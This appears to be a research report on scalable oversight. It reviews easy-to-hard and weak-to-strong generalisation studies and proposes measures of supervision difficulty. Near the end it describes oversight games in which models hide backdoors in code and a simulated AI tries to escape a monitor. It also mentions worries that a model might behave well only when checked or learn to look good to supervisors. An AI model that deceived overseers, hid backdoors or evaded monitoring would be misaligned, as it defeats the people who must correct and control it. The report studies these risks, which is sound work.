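- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the kind of thinking required, on a five-step scale from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
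- the number of reasoning steps
- a score based on model loss, meaning how little probability a set of weaker models gave to the correct answer

The questions came from school science exams, high-school and college science tests, yes-or-no trivia and math word problems. An easy word problem took two or three steps to solve, and a hard one took six to eleven.

With about ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap on every human measure of difficulty tested. Results were similar for smaller models and for most other training methods. Recovery fell as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, recovery was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

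Ten school questions can't teach a model college chemistry, so Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Hase gave some evidence for this in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Trivial examples, such as one about the usual colour of the sky, produced roughly half of the effect, though he called that estimate noisy. The rest seemed to come from showing the model which subject it was dealing with.

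Hase also told Filan that the measures of hardness don't correlate strongly with each other. He thinks questions vary along many dimensions, so one can require difficult reasoning about common knowledge and another easy reasoning about something obscure. Some of the mismatch is deliberate, because exam writers include easy and hard questions at every grade level to rank students within a grade. Hase had hoped to find out which kind of hardness matters most for generalisation, but each dataset came with different measures, and he drew no firm conclusion.

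None of the seven measures records how hard it is to check a proposed answer. Answer length comes closest, since a longer answer takes longer to read, but most of these answers are short multiple-choice options, and checking one of those is usually about as hard as solving the problem.

### Are hard labels expensive?

Hase and colleagues also argued that easy labels can be a better use of a labeling budget. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and trained simple classifiers on equal-cost sets of easy and hard data. More often than not, the easy data gave better results on hard questions. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On college science questions, easy data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

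Both ratios are assumptions. The paper supports the first by noting that its science dataset has 603 college questions and 1,143 high-school ones, but those counts depend on which exams were available as well as on the cost of labelling. For the second, it cites estimates of how often experts answer difficult test questions correctly.

The ratios are plausible if the overseer has to write the answers, but they may be wrong if the overseer can check the model's answers instead. A difficult integral might take an hour to solve and a minute to check by differentiating the result. If the model sometimes gets it right, labeling the hard problem correctly takes little more work than labeling an easy one.

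Hase and colleagues suggested in their first abstract that the scalable oversight problem may be easier than people had thought. They kept this suggestion in the conclusion but dropped it from the revised abstract, which is closer to what they tested. They acknowledge that people had reliably labelled every question they used, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

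### Training a marker instead of a solver

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues used the easier competition mathematics problems, levels 1 to 3 out of 5, to train generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score them.

The generators scored only slightly lower when trained on solutions to easy problems alone. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 35.4% of 500 test problems after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on the easy ones. With a lower-quality set of solutions, the scores were 25.6% and 24.8%. These figures understate the difficulty of the transfer because the test problems covered all five levels, and including easy problems narrows the gap.

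The evaluators learned from labels on individual steps as well as on final answers. The researchers had a generator write many solutions to each problem, then held a vote on the answer that gave more weight to solutions the evaluator scored higher. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote of 256 solutions. Part of the difference could come from the larger number of solutions, but using the evaluator also beat a plain vote with the same number of solutions, including on the hard problems.

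The evaluator could also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with human supervision on easy problems only, scored 34.0%, compared with 31.4% when the same model learned directly from solutions at every level. Sun and colleagues did not report a ratio like SGR because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on everything, which would put the ratio above 100%.

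They conclude that evaluators carry over to harder problems better than generators do, and connect this with the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Of the early experiments, this one bears most directly on checking, because the evaluator is a checker. Its skill extended to problems that were harder to solve.

Competition mathematics is a favourable case, though, because many steps in a hard solution, such as expanding a bracket, also appear in easy ones. A checker that has learned to spot a bad expansion can use that skill on level 5 problems. But training an evaluator on short, checkable safety claims may not teach it the skills it needs to decide whether ten studies share a mistaken assumption.

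Sun and colleagues also judged the evaluators mainly by how much they improved the final scores, not by how often they misjudged a step. An evaluator can improve a vote and still accept many wrong solutions. The vote's accuracy was 52.5%, so its answers were still wrong on almost half of the problems.

### A weak model in place of the overseer

Hase told Filan that the same overseer could label the data for his experiment or for the weak-to-strong experiment that Burns and colleagues published in 2023. The overseer would label only the questions they could answer for Hase's experiment, but every question for the weak-to-strong experiment.

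To label only the questions they can answer, overseers must know which ones those are. Someone who hasn't read a book may feel sure that a fluent but inaccurate summary of it is correct. If they sort summaries by their confidence, they will treat that one as easy and mislabel it.

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues didn't divide the questions into easy and hard. A weak model labelled all of them. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

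PGR = (Weak-to-strong − Weak) / (Strong ceiling − Weak)

"Weak" is the score of the weak model, "weak-to-strong" is the score of a strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the "strong ceiling" is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. They tried this on three kinds of task:

| Task | What the weak model had to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Give a yes-or-no verdict, often on a proposed answer | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest strong models |
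| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Training data for ChatGPT's reward model | Predict which of two answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Results on the language questions improved greatly when the training method was changed to encourage the strong model to keep its own confident predictions when they contradicted the weak label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the typical PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

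PGR and SGR start from different baselines, so their percentages aren't comparable. Suppose a weak model scores 30% and a strong model scores 50% with no training. The strong model falls to 45% after training on the weak model's labels, and would reach 70% with correct labels. PGR is (45 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 37.5%, which looks like progress. SGR uses the untrained strong model as its baseline, so it is (45 − 50) / (70 − 50), or −25%. Burns and colleagues found cases like this in chess, where some strong models did worse after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they had without any training.

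Another difficulty is knowing when to stop training. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model often improved at first and then began to copy its supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment added about 15 percentage points to PGR, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't propose it as a method. Hase told Filan that he did not have this problem with clean, easy data, since performance on hard questions kept rising with more training.

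### What the weak model's mistakes were like

Burns and colleagues also changed the kind of mistakes in the labels while keeping the number the same. When they flipped labels at random, the strong model could ignore the mistakes and do much better than its labels. When the mistakes followed a pattern that the strong model could easily reproduce, it did little better than its labels.

The most extreme version added a sentence to every question giving the weak model's answer, so the strong model only had to repeat it. With ordinary training, average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the improved method, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

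This matters a great deal for tasks that people check badly. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human mistakes are systematic by definition, and a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting them. Burns and colleagues accept that their results could be too optimistic for this reason. They also note that their models' pretraining data probably covered many of the test topics, in text written by people who knew the answers. A future system may have knowledge that no person has written down, which could be harder to elicit.

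In the reward model data, the "correct" label is the human preference itself, so a PGR of 100% would mean that the strong model predicts people's preferences as well as it can. If people prefer a confident false summary to a cautious true one, a model with a perfect score would predict that mistaken preference.

### Easy chess puzzles

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues ran a test closer to Hase's. They trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, using rating cutoffs from 800 to 1,300 to define "easy", and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. Training improved the average score over all puzzles and often helped on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse, so SGR there would be about zero or negative.

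Chess puzzles are hard to solve, but a chess program can check a proposed move almost at once. Even so, training on easy puzzles didn't always help models with hard ones, though the models had seen a great many chess games in pretraining. Preliminary results were much better on language questions that GPT-4 had ranked by difficulty. Whether easy data is enough seems to depend on the task.

### Difficulty for models

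*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) later replaced human measures of difficulty with records of how language models had answered each question. It used six test sets, each with results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In the simple version they used, each question has a difficulty b and each model has an ability θ, and

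probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 73% if its ability is one unit higher and about 12% if it is two units lower. Fitting all the answers at once gives each question a difficulty that accounts for the ability of the models that failed it.

Kordi and colleagues then divided each test set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the others. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to their training data. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the models did worse than before training. On one set of knowledge questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups but quickly lost that advantage on the harder half. Training on hard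 questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

They read this as a challenge to the 2024 results, and on some of the tests it is, but the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. SGR is a ratio, so it can be high even when training helps very little. If easy examples add one percentage point and hard ones also add one, SGR is 100%, while Kordi and colleagues would record almost no generalisation. Their results on the school science questions were like this, with gains near zero whatever the models trained on. They also started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used base models, which may have more to gain from a few examples that show them what to do.

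Like the programming problems that defeated strong models, the hardest groups may also contain a disproportionate share of faulty questions.

Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between their scores and most human measures of difficulty. They point out that some of the questions that are hardest for models may be among the easiest for people. An overseer could easily label those questions. Their pessimistic result is therefore no better evidence about the limits of supervision than the optimistic one, since both concern questions with known answers. They also note that their conclusions may not extend to fields where reliable labels are hard to get.

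In 2026 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the task of improving weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed and tested methods, trying to raise PGR. A program can compute PGR when somebody holds the correct labels, so this is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. The agents' success is therefore evidence about research that can be scored automatically. Learning whether a method also works where no labels exist is a fuzzy task, because somebody would have to judge how closely the experiment resembles that situation.

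### The same model with three different scores

The experiments differ in what they call hard, but all of them mark the test answers against something already known.

| Experiment | What made a task "hard" | What the test answers were marked against |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | School grade, reasoning steps and five other measures | Stored answers |
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | The competition's difficulty level | Stored answers |
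| Burns and colleagues, main experiments | The weak model's own mistakes | Stored answers or recorded human preferences |
| Kordi and colleagues | Failure by many language models | Stored answers |

An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose researchers have 70 tasks and somehow know the right answer to all of them. Sixty are hard to solve, of which 45 are easy to check, like a crossword, and 15 are hard to check, like a safety argument. The other ten are easy to solve but hard to check, like the book summary. "Easy" here means easy for a person with the right materials, so an untrained model may still do badly.

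| Tasks | Number | Untrained | Trained on easy data | Trained on hard data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to solve, easy to check | 45 | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| Hard to solve, hard to check | 15 | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Easy to solve, hard to check | 10 | 30% | 40% | 80% |

Researchers who select tasks by how hard they are to solve use the first two rows. After training on easy data, the model's accuracy on these 60 tasks is (45 × 80 + 15 × 40) / 60, or 70%. After training on hard data, it is (45 × 85 + 15 × 80) / 60, or 83.75%. SGR is therefore (70 − 30) / (83.75 − 30), or about 74%.

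Researchers who select tasks by how hard the answers are to check will use the last two rows. On those 25 tasks, SGR is (40 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 20%.

In practice, researchers would probably have to leave out all 25, because nobody could supply reliable answers to mark them against. That would leave only the first row, where SGR is 50/55, or 91%. The same model with the same training gets 91%, 74% or 20%, depending on which tasks count as hard. The published range of 70% to 100% is compatible with either good or very poor results on tasks that people can't check, because the experiments didn't include such tasks.

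### Four mistaken inferences

It is easy to draw more from these experiments than they support:

- Someone may conclude that a model will do well where supervision fails because it did well on problems that were harder to solve. In the example, this means expecting 74% on the 25 tasks where the figure is 20%.
- Someone may count tasks as impossible to supervise because few people can solve them. Overseers could have supervised the 45 crossword-like tasks directly by checking the model's answers. Good results from easy data on those tasks save labelling effort, but they don't show that a model can manage without supervision.
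- Someone may leave out tasks that are easy to solve and hard to check. The ten summary-like tasks never enter a "hard" set sorted by school grade or reasoning steps, although they may be harder to supervise than an olympiad problem.
- Someone may forget that the test contains only questions that people could label. This removes the 15 safety-like tasks before anyone computes a score, so a larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

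The mistakes can also make supervision look harder than it is. A model that fails on the hardest chess puzzles after training on easy ones may only need training on hard puzzles, and a program can grade its answers.

### The case for using these experiments as stand-ins

Hase told Filan that his method used "hard test questions that we secretly know the label to" in place of questions that are really hard to label. The best defence of this choice is that a model's answer to a college physics question depends on its pretraining and the examples it has been given, which would be the same if no answer key existed. Withholding the labels from training therefore reproduces the position of an overseer who doesn't have them.

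This argument is strong when a task is hard to check only because the overseer lacks time or expertise. For example, a physicist can mark a college physics paper that a school teacher can't. An experiment closely copies that situation if it trains on questions the teacher can mark and uses the physicist's answers for the test. Sun and colleagues compare their approach with "sandwiching", a proposal for testing scalable oversight in which experts evaluate what non-experts achieve with AI help. Much of the work companies want from AI systems probably falls into this group, since somebody could check it at a price.

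The argument is weaker when people tend to be wrong in the same way. On easy questions, the right answer is also the one people would approve, so training on them rewards a model equally for learning to give the right answer or the approved one. The two also match on hard questions with a reliable answer key, so a high test score can't show which one the model has learned to give. They differ only on questions that people misjudge, and reliable test sets leave those out.

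Pretraining may make this worse. The text that models learn from contains plenty of college physics, so a few examples can get a model to use that knowledge. On a question that most people get wrong, the text will mostly contain the wrong answer. A model that has learned to answer like a well-informed person could do very well on physics and still repeat the common mistake.

Filan raised a related worry that a model with its own goals might cooperate when people can check its work and behave differently when they can't. Hase agreed that learning human values may differ from learning mathematics or biology, because pretraining may not teach values as reliably. He would like to see similar experiments on reward models, in which researchers give a model partial information about what people want and then inspect its behaviour closely. He added that these experiments would still need situations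 in which somebody can tell good behaviour from bad.

Hase also limited his conclusions to systems that already have the ability in question. He finds his results promising for a very capable model that mostly needs steering towards the right task. For something truly new, he thinks a better comparison is older research in which neural networks often failed to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. A new kind of safety argument may require both new ability and steering, since the system would have to find an argument that nobody has written down and then report honestly on how strong it is.

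## How to measure difficulty of supervision

The experiments on training with easy problems did not measure how often a person would accept a wrong answer, which is what matters when people supervise a model by grading its work.

### What to record

For each task, a useful record contains:

- the system that produced the answers, the share of its answers that are right, and whether it has trained on this overseer's verdicts
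- the overseer, and how often they would write a wrong answer themselves
- the overseer's false acceptance and false rejection rates on that system's answers
- the time the overseer needs to reach a set accuracy, such as 95%
- the overseer's figures again with whatever help they would have in practice, such as an AI critic

Researchers must use answers from the system under supervision, because the same checker can accept 32% of one model's wrong solutions and 83% of another's. They must also set the target accuracy in advance, because overseers can work faster by being careless. They can then give several groups different time limits and look for the shortest limit at which a group reaches the target. If no group reaches it, they should report that.

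Here is an invented record for two tasks, a timetable and a summary. The overseer has 30 minutes to check each answer. To help the overseer, a program lists clashes in the timetable, and a model points to the page behind each claim in the summary.

| | Exam timetable for 400 students | Two-page summary of a 300-page inquiry report |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are wrong | 80% | 40% |
| Overseer would write a wrong answer | 95% | 90% |
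| False acceptance, alone / with help | 2% / 0% | 60% / 35% |
| False rejection, alone / with help | 1% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Checking difficulty, alone / with help | 1.8% / 0% | 30% / 20% |
| Time to 95% accuracy, alone / with help | 10 minutes / 1 minute | 8 hours / 3 hours |

The model fails at timetables twice as often as at summaries, so timetables are harder to solve. But summaries are harder to supervise, with a supervision difficulty of 30%, compared with 1.8% for timetables. The formula for trust in accepted answers gives 93% for timetables and 69% for summaries without help.

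### GPQA: a worked case of labelling difficulty

Labelling difficulty is the simplest of these figures to measure, because it takes only an answer key and people to answer the questions. GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

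Labelling difficulty is therefore about 0.35 for the experts and 0.66 for the non-experts. Guessing would give 0.75, so most of the non-experts' labels would be useless for training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested members of the public on questions from GPQA's hardest subset. They did about as badly, getting 38.3% right individually and 44.3% by majority vote.

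These figures also limit how well an overseer can check answers by solving the question and comparing. Suppose that a model gets 70% of the questions right, that its errors are independent of the overseer's, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. An expert would reject 35% of the right answers and accept about 12% of the wrong ones, misjudging 28% of answers overall, which is the checking difficulty. Accepting every answer would misjudge 30%. Non-experts who check this way would misjudge 53%, so they would do much better to accept everything. Once a model is better than its overseer, the overseer needs something other than their own answer to go on, such as an argument they can follow.

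### Finding errors that the overseer can't see

GPQA has an answer key because specialists wrote the questions. But in the cases that worry researchers most, the overseer is the best judge available, and counting their errors requires knowing the correct answers they missed. Researchers have four ways around this problem.

Researchers can use overseers who know less than experts do. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. For example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model. They may prompt or train it however they like, but may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors then judge the result. In the discussion of the post, a commenter argued that the main danger is a model that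 learns to look good to its supervisors, and wanted the experts kept entirely out of the training. The respondent agreed, since otherwise the experiment would no longer resemble the situation it is meant to represent.

Sandwiching can't detect mistakes that the experts make too. If doctors share a false belief about a treatment, they will approve advice that repeats it.

Researchers can also estimate how often supervisors make mistakes by comparing their decisions with what happened later. For example, three years after a journal editor accepts a paper, other laboratories may have tried to repeat its experiment. The resulting error rate doesn't depend on anybody's opinion at the time of the decision. But an error that nobody discovers counts as a correct decision, so the measured false acceptance rate is too low.

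Another source of truth is research that people have finished but the model hasn't seen, such as the unpublished proofs in First Proof and the unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used. Both projects measured the quality of the models' work. To measure an overseer's errors instead, researchers would give the model's paper to a reviewer who doesn't know the human result, and compare the verdict with that of someone who does. The human result might be wrong, though, or the model might have found a different correct answer. The method also covers only questions that people have answered, and each question works only until its result is published and enters the training data of later models.

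Finally, researchers can plant errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged answers an AI system had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. Participants saw either the original document, the three most relevant passages, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. For each group, the researchers recorded time, accuracy, confidence and the share of answers participants accepted.

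When the share of wrong answers is known, a group's acceptance rate sets a minimum on the fraction of them it accepted. If 30% of the answers are wrong and a group accepts 85% of all answers, it must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones. Right answers can account for at most 70 of the 85 points, so at least 15 must come from the 30% that are wrong.

People tend to plant errors that they would recognise, but a trained model's remaining errors may be different. Planting many errors can also make checkers more alert than they would be in ordinary work, where most answers are right.

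### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of Cotra's design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. To simplify it, they let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and used an answer key instead of experts.

One group of five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws on school, university and professional exams. Another group answered 100 questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question. They answered these questions with a model's help and a separate sample without it, for comparison.

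| Share of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Some of their methods amounted to asking for a certificate. On the stories, participants asked the model to quote the passage containing the answer and then searched the text for the quotation. On the exam questions, they asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. The model was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where participants saw it invent things that weren't in the text.

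Participants also became more confident, though not always with good reason. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report that people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

The results exclude one person from each group. These two scored 84% and 89% working alone, far above the other participants and above the model. The researchers left them out because the design requires people who lack something the model has, and acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't see, so that people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

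The experiment measured what this report calls labelling difficulty, with and without help. Help lowered it from 0.43 to 0.25 on MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.23 on QuALITY. Participants chose their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting the model's, so the experiment doesn't provide false acceptance or false rejection rates.

### People checking with help in 2025 and 2026

Later studies had people judge AI systems' answers directly, and found that the form of help people received mattered. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web 87.7%.

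The researchers had the AI fact-checker judge each sentence up to 50 times to measure how often it agreed with itself. On the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help. Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied too much on the AI. Raters who saw only the search results and selected evidence did better, and the combined accuracy with their judgments reached 91.3%. If they judged the same 280 sentences, that implies they were right on about 85% of them. Raters who see evidence without a verdict have to judge for themselves, so the AI's mistakes are less likely to mislead them.

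The gain did not carry over to a wider set of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested more than 420 members of the public on questions from nine sources, including specialist knowledge, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. On the eight sources used to combine verdicts, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best method they found for dividing the questions between the model and people was right 69.3% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect division would have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was poor at identifying those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance.

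Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least sure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. They also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure of. This helped on long documents but not on deception. Given a conversation in which an AI offered gardening advice, the model split it into questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

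An average can therefore improve while overseers keep accepting the same wrong answers. Speed can mislead in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser for them. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong result even though a person was watching.

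The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The estimates from twelve participants are rough, but measuring only time would have made the display look like a clear success.

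### When the checker is a model

Developers increasingly use models as checkers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared how well models produce facts with how well they recognise them. They trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

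The gap was similar for real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its solving difficulty was 0.5, its false rejection rate 0.20 and its false acceptance rate 0.12. If half of the proposed scores are right, its checking difficulty is 0.16. If two friends disagree about a score and each asks the model to confirm theirs, about 70% of the time it will agree with only the friend who is right, and about 2% of the time with only the friend who is wrong. Otherwise it will agree with both or neither.

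The figures depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. In a test with music charts, models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one. A checker like that would pass an out-of-date answer that it would not give itself.

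Overall accuracy can also hide changes in the two error rates. When Davidson and colleagues let OpenAI's models reason for longer, the models' overall accuracy at checking barely changed, but they accepted more of both the right and the wrong statements. Smaller versions of the models also lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than of their ability to accept right ones. Companies that use small models as checkers to save money should therefore measure false acceptance separately.

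A checker may not have to be stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were under a second model. On MMLU, a wrong answer was more improbable than a right one with probability 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the answering model's own uncertainty instead gave 0.59. How much better the checker was at the questions made no clear difference to the result, so Gorbett and Jana conclude that a model of similar size from a different family is enough for such tasks. A stronger checker did help on trivia questions that came with a source text.

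Models of the same size can still differ in ability. In the best of the study's same-sized pairs, the checker answered 72% of the questions correctly and the model it checked answered 56%. The study included no checker weaker than the model it checked, which is the case that matters most for supervising very capable systems. In a trivia test where the two models were almost equally accurate, the signal was slightly worse than guessing. Asking the checker directly whether an answer was right worked little better than guessing. On school maths problems, the most reliable method was for the checker to solve the problem itself and compare answers, which scored 0.90 against 0.62 for the reading method. This takes more computation and works only when the checker can solve the problem.

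Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied weaker checkers directly. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it.
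- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rates models' general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. It estimates how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger, even if oversight could proceed in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. The estimates for the four games studied were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

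A success rate of this kind can mix the difficulty of making an attack work with the difficulty of catching it. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors escaped notice about as often as those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues add that many of these backdoors would be obvious to a person, and that real attempts might be harder to catch because the models were told to deceive but not trained to.

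### Which measure suits which claim

The right measure depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it.

| Claim | Measure | Whom to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better at chemistry than most chemists | Solving difficulty | Chemists, with the same questions and time |
| Easy examples can replace answers that experts would have to write | Labelling difficulty | The experts who would write them |
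| Users' ratings will make the model more accurate | Checking difficulty | Users, on this model's answers, before and after training |
| One human reviewer per change is enough | Checking difficulty, above all false acceptance | Reviewers, on changes like those they will receive |

Solving difficulty is a suitable measure for claims about capability, labelling difficulty for claims about training on written answers, and checking difficulty for claims about rewards, preferences and review. Some claims need two measures. For example, SGR and PGR measure how much of the benefit of good labels remains when the supervision is easier to get, so a study that reports either should also report labelling difficulty to show that the good labels were hard to get.

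When a program supplies the reward, that program is the checker. A developer who trains a model on test results should know how many wrong solutions pass the tests, however hard the programming problems are. Likewise, a developer who uses an AI judge to score answers against a list of criteria should know how many wrong answers the judge accepts.

### Objections to measuring supervision

These measures take far more work than marking answers against a stored key. Estimating a false acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, someone has to determine whether each of about 2,000 answers is correct to find that many. Jain and colleagues recruited people for 800 hours of rating just to measure unaided accuracy. Xu and colleagues calculated that their large study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as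 small as the one they observed. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors are less like the model's own. A developer can also limit the full measurement to the few tasks on which a decision depends.

The results also depend on the overseer. Two of Bowman's ten participants could do unaided what the other eight couldn't do even with the model's help, so a company that hired only people like those two would face a different supervision difficulty on the same task. Supervision difficulty is still meaningful, just as solving difficulty is meaningful even though it varies with the solver. Reporting the range across overseers as well as the average would show how much the choice of people matters.

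The strongest objection is that the figures go out of date quickly. In 2022, people working with a model beat the model alone by about ten points. In 2026, with a newer model and different questions, adding people's judgments gained less than half a point. Even with the same assistant, Jain and colleagues found that as raters gained practice, seeing the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pointed to an answer began to make them worse. Training the model on the overseer's verdicts also changes the errors the overseer has to find. Each figure therefore needs a date and the names of the model and the assistant, and developers have to measure again whenever they change either.
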